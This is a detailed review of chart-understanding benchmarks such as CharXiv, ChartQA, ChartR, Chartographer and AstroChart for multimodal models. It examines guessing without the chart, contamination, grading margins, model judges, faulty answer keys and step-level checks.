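Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make reasonable guesses at CharXiv's questions without seeing the charts. It got 10.8% of the reasoning questions and 19.9% of the descriptive questions right.

The reasoning score can be corrected for guessing. Suppose a model works out a share *k* of the answers from the chart and guesses the rest with a success rate *g*. Its score *s* is then

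s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

The last column of the table applies this formula to GPT-4o. The numbers of questions follow from the published percentages.

| Answer type | Questions | Without chart | With chart | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in chart | 440 | 4.3% | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Text in general | 99 | 39.4% | 61.6% | 36.7% |
| Number in chart | 232 | 5.6% | 47.8% | 44.7% |
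| Number in general | 229 | 16.2% | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| All reasoning questions | 1,000 | 10.8% | 47.1% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o seemed to do best on "text in general" questions, but this type ranks third after the correction. The answers to many of these questions probably come from a short list, such as "yes" and "no". Eleven of the 24 models in the study did worse on these questions with the chart than GPT-4o did without it.

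The correction is rough, because the questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to read from the chart. But it shows that guessing explains little of a very high score. Correcting for GPT-4o's guessing rate lowers Claude Mythos Preview's score on the reasoning questions from 93.2% to 92.4%. Even if a newer model could guess 30% of the answers, the corrected score would be 90.3%.

Without the chart, GPT-4o would have done better on the descriptive questions by always replying "Not Applicable", which would score 25% because one in four of these questions has no answer in the chart. On questions that involve counting axis labels, GPT-4o got 5.4% right without the chart and the best open model got 5.8% right with it, so the open model did about as well as guessing.

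### Template questions and guessing

Shen and colleagues argue that template questions and simple charts let models bypass the image. For example, they say FigureQA's 15 templates make it easy for large models to score well without truly understanding the chart. They do not report a test without images, and when Kahou and colleagues gave a network only FigureQA's questions, it did no better than chance. Reddy and colleagues found a shortcut in FigureQA, ranking the bars or slices by size, but it still requires looking at the chart.

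Templates make guessing easier when some answers are much more common than others. CharXiv's descriptive questions come from templates, and GPT-4o guessed 25.7% of the counting questions correctly. A text-only control can reveal whether a benchmark has this problem.

A recent control found a much larger problem. Zhong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*, built a benchmark called LayerWiseBench from generated charts and tested seven open models on its 727 multiple-choice questions. The questions are of three types:

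- *Layer attribution* questions ask which of four groups a chart element belongs to: reference elements such as axes, data marks, standalone text such as titles, or dependent elements such as legends.
- *Layer binding* questions ask which label, category or legend entry belongs to a given mark.
- *Visibility ordering* questions ask which of two overlapping elements is in front.

| Question type | Questions | Random guess | Models without chart | Models with chart |
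|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer attribution | 316 | 25% | 78–92% | 80–94% |
| Layer binding | 315 | 29% | 26–72% | 76–97% |
| Visibility ordering | 96 | 50% | 36–68% | 50–65% |

The chart made little difference to most models on the attribution questions. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 93.4% with the chart and 92.4% without it, and InternVL3-8B scored higher without it (87.0%) than with it (79.8%). This is probably because the prompt defines the four groups and the question names the element, so a model can classify a legend, for example, from the prompt's statement that legends are dependent elements.

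Zhong and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They told the language model that worded their questions to make each one require looking at the chart. They also audited 100 questions, and 99 passed. But the audit checked whether the chart was enough to answer each question, not whether the question could be answered without it.

The binding questions depended more on the chart, although Qwen3.5-27B still got 71.8% right without it. Some other models' text-only scores understate how well they can guess. For example, 114 of MiniCPM-V-4.5's replies to the 315 binding questions matched none of the choices and were counted as wrong.

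Visibility ordering has 96 two-choice questions, so random guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%. InternVL3-8B scored 67.7% without the chart, while the highest score among the seven models with the chart was 64.6%. The wording or the order of the choices may have favoured InternVL3-8B's guesses, so even the best score with the chart is weak evidence that a model could see which element was in front.

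### New questions and new charts

Benchmarks often come with a training set whose charts and questions resemble those in the test set. Training on it is legitimate, and it may teach a model to read charts. But the model may also learn habits that work only for that benchmark's chart styles and question patterns.

Wang and colleagues tested for this before they built CharXiv. They took 174 items from DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA and made two altered sets by hand:

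1. In the modified-question set, they kept the charts and wrote new questions that did not follow the old templates.
2. In the modified-chart set, they replaced the charts with figures from research papers that looked about as complex and suited the same types of question.

They gave all three sets to open models known to have trained on DVQA's and ChartQA's training sets, and to proprietary models. SPHINX V2, an open model, fell the most, from 63.2% (110 correct answers) on the original items to 28.7% (50 correct answers) with the new questions. Most of the other open models also did much worse on both altered sets, while the proprietary models' scores hardly changed.

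The proprietary models' results suggest that the altered items were not simply harder. Wang and colleagues conclude that the open models' training data was too similar to the old tests, which made the models look more capable than they were. Many open models had beaten proprietary models on the original 174 items. On CharXiv's reasoning questions, SPHINX V2 scored 16.1%, about a third of GPT-4o's score.

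In the same experiment, the strongest models of 2024 could answer new questions about old charts and old types of question about new charts, so their scores did not depend on a familiar format. This does not show that the questions test deep reasoning, because a model that has learned only to retrieve and compare values can also generalise well.

Wang and colleagues' test is better evidence about the effect of familiar training data than Huang and colleagues' new questions about ChartQA charts, which seem to contradict its result. GPT-4o did much worse on the new questions, but so did every other model Huang and colleagues tried, which suggests that the questions were harder. Huang and colleagues also compared the results with scores on the whole of ChartQA, whereas Wang and colleagues compared altered items with the originals.

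### The same data in a different picture

Another way to test a model is to change how a chart looks while keeping its data and the correct answer. In *Unraveling the Truth*, Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) did this by redrawing ChartQA data in different ways for a test set called RobustCQA. They also sorted ChartQA items by complexity. They found substantial weaknesses in the models' robustness and consistency, and said that models need to get better at extracting data from charts without printed values.

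Mukhopadhyay and colleagues propose, among other remedies, training models on the kinds of alteration that cause errors. This could make the models more robust, but it would also make the altered charts another familiar style, so a later test would need alterations that were not used in training.

Other researchers have imitated the flaws that occur in charts and questions in everyday use. *CHAOS* applies ten kinds of alteration to the image, including bad lighting and specks on a camera lens, and five to the question, including typing errors and faulty speech recognition. *Losing the Plot* (2025) presents 1,500 charts with corrupted or hidden parts, and reports that models invented values and misread trends. If an invented value happens to be right, a benchmark that scores only final answers will count the guess as correct, just as if the model had read the value from the chart.

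### Checking the steps

*ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines altered charts with a check of the intermediate steps. It has 200 charts and 1,652 questions. Each chart also comes in four altered versions: blurred, noisy, watermarked, and with its data labels removed. With five images per question, this makes 8,260 image-question pairs.

Each complex question breaks down into four to ten sub-questions. In one example, a chart gives participation rates for five sports: soccer 30%, basketball 25%, baseball 20%, tennis 15% and swimming 10%. The complex question asks for the difference between the most popular sport and the two least popular ones combined. The sub-questions lead to the answer in six steps:

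1. List the rate for each sport.
2. Find the two lowest, which are tennis and swimming.
3. Add them to get 25%.
4. Find the highest, which is soccer.
5. Read its rate, 30%.
6. Subtract 25 from 30 to get 5 percentage points.

A model can reach the right answer despite an error along the way. For example, if it misreads basketball's rate as 24%, the final answer is still 5. ChartR therefore has one measure for the final answer alone and another that also requires every earlier step to be correct. The table shows both for four models, with the stricter one in brackets.

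| Version | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% (81.0%) | 90.5% (75.0%) | 70.0% (55.5%) | 56.5% (22.5%) |
| Blurred | 91.5% (76.5%) | 88.0% (74.5%) | 72.5% (58.0%) | 62.0% (29.0%) |
| Noisy | 91.0% (76.5%) | 89.5% (68.0%) | 71.5% (55.5%) | 57.5% (21.5%) |
| Watermarked | 90.5% (76.0%) | 85.5% (64.5%) | 74.0% (56.0%) | 55.0% (22.0%) |
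| No data labels | 86.0% (70.0%) | 44.5% (20.0%) | 46.0% (21.0%) | 38.0% (7.0%) |

On the original charts, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same number of final answers right, but GPT-5 mini more often got every step right too. InternVL3.5-8B made an error in an intermediate step on 60% of the questions it answered correctly. Some of those errors, like the misread basketball rate, were probably harmless, so these answers were probably not all lucky guesses. Still, the 60% figure shows that a correct final answer from a model like this one is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

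Chen and colleagues report sharp drops on the altered charts and conclude that models rely on text instead of true visual understanding. For these four models, blur, noise and watermarks had little effect on the final answers. Only removing the data labels lowered scores much, and even then GPT-5 mini lost just 4.5 points. The conclusion fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score fell by half, much better than it fits GPT-5 mini.

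The sub-questions also help to locate the errors. Chen and colleagues estimated that replacing wrongly extracted values with the correct ones would fix 70% to 95% of the errors that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B made in later steps such as comparison and calculation. Misread values therefore seem to cause many of the failures on long questions, as they did on ChartQAPro.

### Test items in the training data

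Contamination, in which test items or close copies enter a model's training data, is a more serious problem than familiarity with the test's style. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Blurring the chart will not expose this, because the remembered answer is still correct.

Wang and colleagues kept the answers for more than half of CharXiv's charts secret as a precaution. If a model did much better on the charts with public answers than on the rest, it would probably have seen those answers in training. GPT-4o showed no such gap when CharXiv came out, but the public answers had not yet had time to spread. Keeping answers private also offers only partial protection, because the papers that contain the charts are online and their text may describe the same results.

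A more direct test is to change the data so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. *Chartographer* did this for 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum. A multimodal model converted each chart into data and plotting code, then compared the redrawn chart with the original and revised it up to five times. People reviewed the difficult cases. A program then produced ten versions of each chart with new data and calculated the answers.

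The redrawn chart with the original data is a control. If a model fails on that chart too, the redrawing may be the cause. The averages below cover nine proprietary models.

| Benchmark | Models | Original chart | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Average | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| ChartQA | GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 94.7% | 91.6% |
| CharXiv | Average | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% |
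| CharXiv | GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| ChartMuseum | Average | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| ChartMuseum | GPT-5.4 | 70.4% | 71.8% | 55.4% |

Memorised answers do not seem to explain much of these models' scores, which would have fallen sharply on the new data if the models had answered mostly from memory. On ChartQA, the average fell by only three points. On CharXiv, the average with new data was slightly higher than on the original charts, though 3.4 points lower than on charts redrawn with the original data. The redrawn charts were often sharper than the originals, which may have made them easier to read.

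Some open models also did well. Qwen3-VL-8B fell only from 90.7% to 88.2% on ChartQA, while LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B fell from 70.7% to 61.2%. Open models are therefore not necessarily as fragile as those Wang and colleagues tested in 2024.

ChartMuseum is the exception, with an average fall of 12 points. Scores hardly changed when the charts were redrawn with the same data, so redrawing did not cause the fall. Memorized answers could explain this pattern, since they would still be right when the data stayed the same. But GPT-4.1's score also fell, from 50.7% to 39.2%, and OpenAI released that model in April 2025, a month before ChartMuseum came out. Its training data may have included some of the charts from the web, but is unlikely to have included the benchmark's questions.

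*Chartographer* found that models failed most often when the new data required a different kind of visual reasoning. A change in the data can remove an easy visual solution. In the ChartMuseum question about rent and income, for example, New York stood out because its rent bar almost covered its income bar. If several cities had nearly equal ratios, a model would have to compare them much more closely. Success on the easy original chart would not show that the model could answer the same question about other data.

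## How answers are graded

Every score also depends on a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the answer key. A name or label is fairly easy to check, but a number read from an unlabeled bar is an estimate, so the benchmark's developers have to decide how much error to allow.

### The 5% rule

Most chart benchmarks use relaxed accuracy, which counts a numerical answer as correct if

|prediction − answer| ≤ 0.05 × |answer|

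Methani and colleagues used this 5% margin in PlotQA because they considered an exact match too strict for decimals, but text answers still had to match exactly. ChartQA adopted the rule in 2022, and *ChartAgent* lists seven other chart papers that use it. Wang and colleagues graded CharXiv's numerical questions with a model judge, but *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applies the 5% rule to them, so two published CharXiv scores may come from different grading rules.

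The margin grows with the size of the answer, so it is too lenient when the numbers on a chart are large but close together. Years are the clearest case. If the correct answer is 2015, the margin is 100.75 years, and any year from 1915 to 2115 passes. Huang and colleagues point out that ChartQA allows the 5% margin for any numerical answer, so 1995 and 2008 count as a match. One ChartQA question about rising tourist arrivals in Latvia has the answer 2009, and a model could give almost any year in living memory and be marked correct.

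ChartQAPro fixes this by requiring an exact match when the answer is a year. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) notes the same difference between the two benchmarks' official grading rules.

The problem also affects ordinary values when an axis does not start at zero. Suppose a bar chart with an axis from 90 to 100 shows the percentage of books returned on time at the four invented libraries: Ashby 92, Burley 96, Carrow 94 and Denton 99. For a question about Burley, the rule accepts anything from 91.2 to 100.8. A model that reads any of the other three bars by mistake is still marked correct.

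The rule is much stricter about differences, as it was for the chart of library visits. Here, Burley is 4 points ahead of Ashby, so an answer can be off by only 0.2. If the correct answer is zero, the answer must be exact.

It is also unclear why the margin should be 5%. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) uses 2%, after a study in which people's estimates were consistently within 2% of the true value. But PlotQA's annotators often missed the 5% margin. Both results could be right if PlotQA's charts were harder to read precisely, which would be a reason not to use the same percentage for every chart.

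The choice of margin affects models' scores more than their ranking. *ChartAgent* compared ten systems at six margins from 0.1% to 15%, and the same system came first every time. In *PlotGround*, tightening the margin from 5% to 2% lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by almost 14 points but left the order of the five models unchanged.

### Alternatives to a fixed percentage

EvoChart-QA applies the 5% margin only to estimated values and requires an exact answer when the value is printed on the chart. This fixes the problem with years and penalises careless reading of labels. It does not help with the library chart, where the values are not printed and an answer read from the wrong bars would still pass.

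Lu and colleagues measure errors against the length of the axis in AstroChart, their astronomy benchmark. For questions that ask for a value from the chart, the score is

S = 1 − |prediction − answer| / (axis length), if this is above 0.9, and otherwise 0.

The library chart's axis spans 10 points. An answer of 95.5 for Burley scores 0.95, while 92, the value of Ashby's bar, scores zero. But on an axis from 0 to 1,000, a model that answers 100 when the correct value is 20 scores 0.92. If a model gives more numbers than the answer key contains, the scorer averages them, so "between 40 and 60" earns full marks when the answer is 50.

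ChartMuseum asks for comparisons instead of estimates when a chart has no printed values. This makes grading simple, but it doesn't penalize a model that can't measure bars accurately.

In Chartography, the specialist who wrote each question also set the range of acceptable answers, and three other experts checked it. Garre and colleagues argue that the right precision depends on features such as gridlines, curve thickness and image resolution. Of the 100 answers, 51 have at least one acceptable range, 25 are exact numbers and 24 are names, sets or rankings.

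One question asks for the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart, to the nearest half centimetre. The answer is 101.0 cm, and the accepted range is 100 to 101 cm. One model answered 101.5 cm and failed. The 5% rule would have accepted any answer from about 96 to 106 cm, so a model could have passed even if it read the wrong percentile curve.

Expert ranges have oddities too. On the growth chart, an answer half a centimetre too high fails, but one a full centimetre too low passes. For a question about the temperature at which a compound forms in an alloy, the answer is 350°C and the accepted range is 330 to 370°C, slightly wider than a 5% margin. Setting ranges by hand is also slow, so while it is manageable for 100 questions, it would be impossible for PlotQA's 29 million.

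The table applies each rule to the question about Burley, whose correct answer is 96. The range in the last row is invented.

| Rule | Answer 95.5 (slight misreading) | Answer 92 (wrong bar) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed accuracy | Correct | Correct | Accepts wrong years and nearby bars |
| EvoChart-QA | Correct | Correct | Accepts nearby bars if values are not printed |
| AstroChart | 0.95 | 0 | Lenient about small values on long axes |
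| ChartMuseum | Not asked | Not asked | Does not test precise measurement |
| Chartography, range 95.5–96.5 | Correct | Wrong | Depends on one expert's judgement and costs more |

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat partly correct answers. ChartQAPro scores text answers by counting the single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, dividing by the length of the longer answer, and subtracting the result from 1. Masry and colleagues intended this to give credit for small slips, such as "Females" for "Female", which scores 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. But "increase" and "decrease" differ by only two of eight letters, so a model that gets a trend backwards scores 0.75.

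When an answer is a list, ChartQAPro averages the scores of the items, while Chartography requires every part to be right. One Chartography question asks for the three directions from which strong winds blew longest. A model that named two of the three got no credit, but would have gotten about two-thirds under ChartQAPro's rule.

### Model judges

Fixed rules work badly for longer answers because two correct explanations may share few words. Lu and colleagues also scored answers to AstroChart with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer. A small model they trained on similar questions scored 19.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.3. Under the benchmark's main scoring method, Gemini led 81.3% to 61.5%. The small model had probably learned the wording of the reference answers better than their content.

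The main method uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge such answers. It receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and gives a score from 0 to 1. On 176 answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.816 with those of human graders and differed from them by 0.096 on average, so they account for about two-thirds of the variation in the human scores (0.816² ≈ 0.67). This agreement is good enough to compare models that are far apart, since random errors largely cancel out over many answers, but it leaves room for consistent errors, such as higher scores for a certain style.

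The instructions can also make grading lenient. AstroChart tells its judge to give more credit for similar colours, with blue and purple as the example. That is reasonable for describing a picture, but if a chart has a blue line and a purple line, confusing them means reading the wrong data.

Model judges are more reliable when the task is narrower. CharXiv's judge only marks short answers right or wrong, and it agreed with people 98.5% of the time. Chartography's judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, mostly checks whether a number falls within the expert's range or whether a list is complete. It is not given the chart, so it cannot replace the expert's reading with its own. Garre and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model judges agree well with people, but they report no agreement rate for their own judge.

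A judge related to a tested model may also favour answers that resemble its own. Gemini 3.5 Flash graded its own answers in Chartography, as the paper acknowledges. AstroChart's judge comes from the same company as Janus-Pro-7B, one of the tested models. Neither paper shows that this changed a score, and Chartography's explicit ranges leave its judge little room for favouritism.

It may matter more if the model being tested is related to the model that wrote the questions, since the writer's mistakes can enter the answer key. Masry and colleagues show a draft ChartQAPro question that a model wrote and answered incorrectly. If the human reviewers missed such an error, a model from the same family might misread the chart in the same way and be marked correct.

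AstroChart avoided part of this problem, because Claude 3.5 wrote the questions and was not tested. But GPT-4o was tested after helping to decide which questions to keep. In a check of 200 questions, its decisions matched those of human reviewers 96.5% of the time, but a filter that deleted nothing would have matched them 93% of the time, because the reviewers wanted to delete only 14 questions.

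### Faulty answer keys

Garre and colleagues say that many of the errors that top models still make on older chart benchmarks come from defects in the answer keys. Their paper gives no count or example, and they were introducing a competing benchmark, so the claim needs other support.

There is good evidence that faulty answers are common before review. About 13% of the machine-generated ChartQA pairs that Masry and colleagues checked were incomplete, unanswerable or wrong, and two ChartQAPro annotators at first agreed on only 66% of answers. For AstroChart, experts rated generated question-answer pairs as correct (1), impossible to determine (0) or incorrect (−1). The questions that required astronomy averaged 0.76, so between 12% and 24% were not rated correct. Eight astronomers then spent more than 160 hours reviewing the whole benchmark.

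It is harder to know how many errors survive such reviews. Some do, since CharXiv's question about the "model" with the largest percentage has two defensible answers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.2% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, so at most 6.8% of the keys can be wrong, unless some of the model's answers matched wrong keys. The claim that "many" errors remain is therefore plausible for CharXiv, since even 30 wrong keys in 1,000 questions could account for nearly half of the model's 68 misses.

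Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 30 of 1,000 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. A model could score higher only by giving wrong answers that match the key, perhaps because it had memorised them.

Faulty answer keys also make small differences between top scores hard to interpret. If one model scores 93% on 1,000 questions and another scores 94%, the gap is ten questions, fewer than the number of faulty keys in this example. The second model may be ahead because it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers. Chance adds more uncertainty, since a score of 93% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points either way.

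Selecting questions that models fail can increase a benchmark's share of wrong answer keys. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model failed it, and an accurate model will usually be marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate questions have wrong keys, and at least one model fails half of the other 95. The selection keeps all 5 questions with wrong keys and about 47 with correct ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Chartography's three independent expert checks are a sensible safeguard, but a benchmark without them could seem difficult partly because some of its keys are wrong.

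### Right answers from wrong steps

Even with a perfect answer key, a correct final answer can hide errors in the steps before it, as in ChartR. Conversely, Garre and colleagues found that models often chose the right curve, formula and procedure but got no credit because they misread one value.

Grading the steps can separate these cases. In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state the chart type, write out the data table and then derive the answer. The training rewarded each part as well as the final answer. They also checked whether the numbers in the first three steps of a model's reasoning were within 5% of any value in the chart's true table. The share of numbers that failed this check fell from 31% before training to 18% after on EvoChart-QA, and from 46% to 34% on ChartQAPro.

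This check misses some errors because it accepts any number close to a value in the table. A model that reads Ashby's bar instead of Burley's still passes. In one EvoChart-QA example, a model trained to imitate written solutions read 14% from a line where the correct value was 21%, then added "verification" steps that confirmed the wrong number.

On EvoChart-QA, the method of Sinha and colleagues raised answer accuracy from about 30% to 53%, but the error in the reconstructed tables also rose, from 0.99 to 1.22. The table measure requires every cell to match exactly, so it counts a close estimate as an error. Even so, the result shows that answers can become much more accurate without a matching improvement in the tables that are supposed to support them.

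Another approach is to check where the answer came from. *RefChartQA* (2025) has models draw boxes around the relevant parts of the chart. Its stricter measure requires the model to box every relevant part and nothing else, and the area each box shares with the correct one must be at least half of the area they cover together. This would catch a model that reads the wrong bar, but not one that finds the right bar and misjudges its height. In a PlotQA example from Methani and colleagues, a box with an overlap of 0.58 gave a value of 760 for a bar whose true value was 680, an error of 12%.

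Step-level grading works best for questions with an obvious series of steps to check, such as calculations, and is less suited to visual inference. Someone who sees that one bar almost covers another, as in ChartMuseum's question about rent and income, can answer without writing down any values. A grader that required a table of values would mark this solution down, even though it is quicker and more reliable.

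## Questions that need scientific knowledge: SCI-CQA and AstroChart

Most chart benchmarks, including CharXiv, do not test domain knowledge. But scientific figures have conventions that only readers in the field may know, in addition to panels, printed formulas, annotations and logarithmic scales. For example, astronomers give brighter stars lower magnitudes, so a star's magnitude rises as it fades.

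D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI*, add that a figure's meaning may depend on the measurement technique, the experimental conditions and the neighbouring panels. Figures can vary widely even within one narrow field. Their collection of 1,951 figures from 205 papers on atomic layer deposition and etching, which add or remove very thin layers of material in repeated cycles, spans 49 categories.

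SCI-CQA and AstroChart each address part of this gap. SCI-CQA mainly widens the range of figures, while AstroChart adds questions that require astronomy.

### SCI-CQA's figures and exam questions

Shen and colleagues collected 202,760 figures with captions from papers at 15 computer science conferences. They filtered these with models and by hand, and kept 31,257 data charts and 6,350 flowcharts, 37,607 in all. Each figure comes with its caption and the passages of the paper that refer to it.

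Flowcharts are a separate category in SCI-CQA. In these papers they mostly show the parts of an AI model and how data moves through them. They have no marks whose length or height represents a value, so the depth scale fits them only loosely. They can still be hard to read. One question required models to count the convolutional layers (a common component of image-processing networks) in a corner of a diagram. The correct answer is 12, and every model gave a lower number.

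GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers, but only about 47% of its drafts were correct, so graduate students in computer science reviewed them. Annotators for *SciVQA 2025* (Borisova, Rauscher and Rehm, 2025) similarly changed about 67% of the 21,000 question-answer pairs that Gemini 1.5 Flash had written about figures from language research.

The 5,629 questions in SCI-CQA's final set follow an exam format: 50% are multiple-choice, 40% are true/false and 10% are open-ended. Many need little science. Published examples ask for an axis label or the most spread-out group of points. Others need some computer science, such as a question about whether a network diagram contains a feedback loop.

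The table shows the best proprietary and open models of 2024 on each kind of figure. The composite is the average of the other three columns, and the human composites are the same average of the published exam marks.

| | Multiple choice | True/false | Open-ended | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data charts: GPT-4o | 50.0% | 70.7% | 77.8% | 66.2% |
| Data charts: InternLM-XComposer2 | 50.9% | 54.4% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
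| Data charts: people | 90.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Flowcharts: GPT-4o | 51.0% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 72.6% |
| Flowcharts: InternVL2 | 48.5% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| Flowcharts: people | 97.5% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 88.3% |

Three graduate students took one 84-question test for each kind of figure, so the human scores are rough. Shen and colleagues compared the students' scores with those of only three open models, which made the gap between people and models look larger than it was. The best of these models scored 41 out of 100.

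GPT-4o's 89% on open-ended flowchart questions is the least reliable number in the table, because GPT-4o both drafted the questions and graded the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, which don't need a model judge, GPT-4o got about half right, while people got at least 90%.

### What the surrounding text adds

Shen and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that a figure alone cannot answer, and tested how much the paper's text helped. These are the average marks out of five:

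| What the model received | Data charts | Flowcharts |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Figure and caption | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| Figure and context | 2.42 | 2.36 |
| Figure, caption and context | 2.48 | 3.18 |

They conclude that context is crucial for complex reasoning about charts. But their published example asks for a baseline model's average precision, which the context gives as 0.4776. A model can answer by finding the number in the text, without using the scatter plots. The experiment shows that models can use text that comes with a figure, which is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that they combine the text with the figure.

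A better test is to make the text and the figure disagree. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) put two or three false claims into the captions of figures from research papers and asked models to describe the figures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly followed the figure, and their descriptions still scored 91.3 out of 100. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, mostly repeated the false claims.

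### AstroChart's complexity score

Lu and colleagues developed DomainCQA, a method for building a chart benchmark for any scientific field, and used it to make AstroChart, which has 1,690 questions about 482 charts. The method first scores each chart on ten features, with 0 for simple and 1 for complex.

The last column of the table applies the definitions to an AstroChart scatter plot that compares the inferred ages of six star clusters with ages from earlier research. The plot has red points, a black diagonal line, two dashed blue lines that mark an interval, and two printed equations. Both axes show the logarithm of age.

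| Feature | Scores 1 if the chart has | Star-cluster chart |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Extensive text, arrows or markers | 0 |
| Colour | More than two colours, or a colour bar | 1 |
| Legend | More than three categories, or intricate symbols | 0 |
| Pattern | More than two graphical patterns | 1 |
| Axis | Several dependent axes, such as a second vertical axis | 0 |
| Element | More than two graphical elements | 1 |
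| Scale | A logarithmic, power-law or mixed scale | 1 |
| Formula | Mathematical formulas | 1 |
| Subplot | Several related panels | 0 |
| Type | A complex chart type, such as a heatmap, or very dense data | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

Some of these decisions are close, and counting the equations as annotations could raise the total to 6. The definitions also omit charts with exactly two elements, since one element scores 0 and more than two scores 1. The invented chart of two drugs falls into this gap and scores 0 on every other feature, even though one of the questions about it is at the deepest level. The score therefore measures how busy a chart is, which is separate from question depth.

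On this score, the charts in ChartQA, PlotQA, CharXiv and OpenCQA (another benchmark of real charts) cluster between 1 and 4, while AstroChart's cluster between 4 and 6. AstroChart's average is about 4.5, calculated from the published share of its charts with each feature. Colour is the most common complex feature (78% of charts), and extra axes are the rarest (8%).

This comparison needs some caution because Lu and colleagues devised the measure themselves. The measure gives a printed formula as much weight as a multi-panel layout, and formulas are common in astronomy. They also trained a neural network to assign the scores. In a test on 248 charts, its average precision was 58% and its average recall was 66%, so it often detected features that weren't there and missed others that were.

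A chart with a higher score also isn't necessarily harder for people to read. Astronomers scored 98.6% on AstroChart's basic visual questions, which is higher than the human score on CharXiv's descriptive questions.

### Matching the charts to the field

The mix of features varies between fields. Astronomy charts tend to have more annotations and formulas, for example, while biochemistry charts rely more on colour and multiple panels. For the basic questions, Lu and colleagues wanted a sample with the same mix as astronomy papers in general. They started with one chart and repeated three steps:

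1. Pick one of the ten features at random, such as formulas.
2. Choose a value for it according to how common it is in the whole collection. If 37% of all charts contain formulas, the value is 1 with a probability of 37%.
3. Find a chart that has this value, or comes closest to it, and matches the current chart as well as possible on the other nine features. This becomes the next chart.

The procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that explores a complicated distribution by changing one variable at a time. It selected 305 charts from papers published between 2007 and 2023.

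A simple random sample of 305 charts would usually reproduce the share of each feature to within about 6 percentage points and would tend to preserve common combinations of features, although Lu and colleagues argue that random sampling would not reflect the field's patterns faithfully. The more elaborate method probably gained little, but either method is better than choosing charts by hand for representing a field.

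### Central figures and knowledge questions

For the knowledge questions, Lu and colleagues chose charts that represented a paper's main findings, because a visually complex chart may have little to do with those findings. They took the 1% most-cited papers of each year in six branches of astronomy. They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 compare each figure with the paper's abstract and conclusion and vote for the most representative one. This produced 178 figures, one of which was also in the basic set.

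Experts judged that questions about these figures needed more domain knowledge than questions about charts from the basic set, rating them 3.84 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27. Small trials in biochemistry, economics, medicine and social science gave the same result, with differences of 0.23 to 0.56 points.

But these are also the findings a language model is most likely to know, because other papers, review articles and news stories often repeat the main results of highly cited papers. For example, one AstroChart question is about a kilonova, the glow from a merger of neutron stars. The connection between such mergers and gravitational waves is now standard material in astronomy textbooks.

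The instructions for Claude 3.5, which wrote the questions, made this problem worse. It received each central figure together with the related conclusion from the paper, and had to write a question "answerable based on the given conclusion". The conclusion is text, so the answer may need little from the figure. Three of the resulting questions differ a good deal in what they require:

- One asks how the variety of light curves from a type of supernova helps to measure cosmological parameters. According to the answer key, it gives a fuller understanding of supernovae and reduces systematic errors. An astronomer could write this without seeing the curves.
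- Another asks how the rings in discs around young stars vary from one star to another. The answer describes their number, width and distance from the star, so it requires looking at the figure but hardly any astronomy.
- A third asks how a graph of dust mass against stellar mass supports the idea that collisions between grains limit their growth. A full answer needs both the theory and the graph, because it depends on dust mass rising more than proportionally with stellar mass. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported only that the two masses rise together.

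The instructions for writing questions in *Sci-MMR* (2026), a newer benchmark, are closer to what such a test needs. *Sci-MMR* has a language model write questions for someone who can see the figures but not the article, so that the person has to observe the figures and then interpret those observations. Researchers still have to check whether the finished questions can be answered without the figures.

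Lu and colleagues report no such check for AstroChart. They had GPT-4o remove questions that did not need the chart, but it judged this from each question's wording and was not required to try answering without the chart. Zhong and colleagues' audit of LayerWiseBench had a similar weakness.

### AstroChart's results

Lu and colleagues tested 21 models. The table shows two of the strongest and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. Four astronomy researchers answered a tenth of the questions in each category. The depth column is an estimate based on the published examples.

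| Category | Questions | Usual depth | Researchers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual recognition | 602 | Structure | 98.6% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| Single values | 130 | Value retrieval | 98.6% | 81.2% | 53.8% | 8.9% |
| Ranges of values | 102 | Value retrieval | 93.9% | 75.1% | 60.4% | 8.0% |
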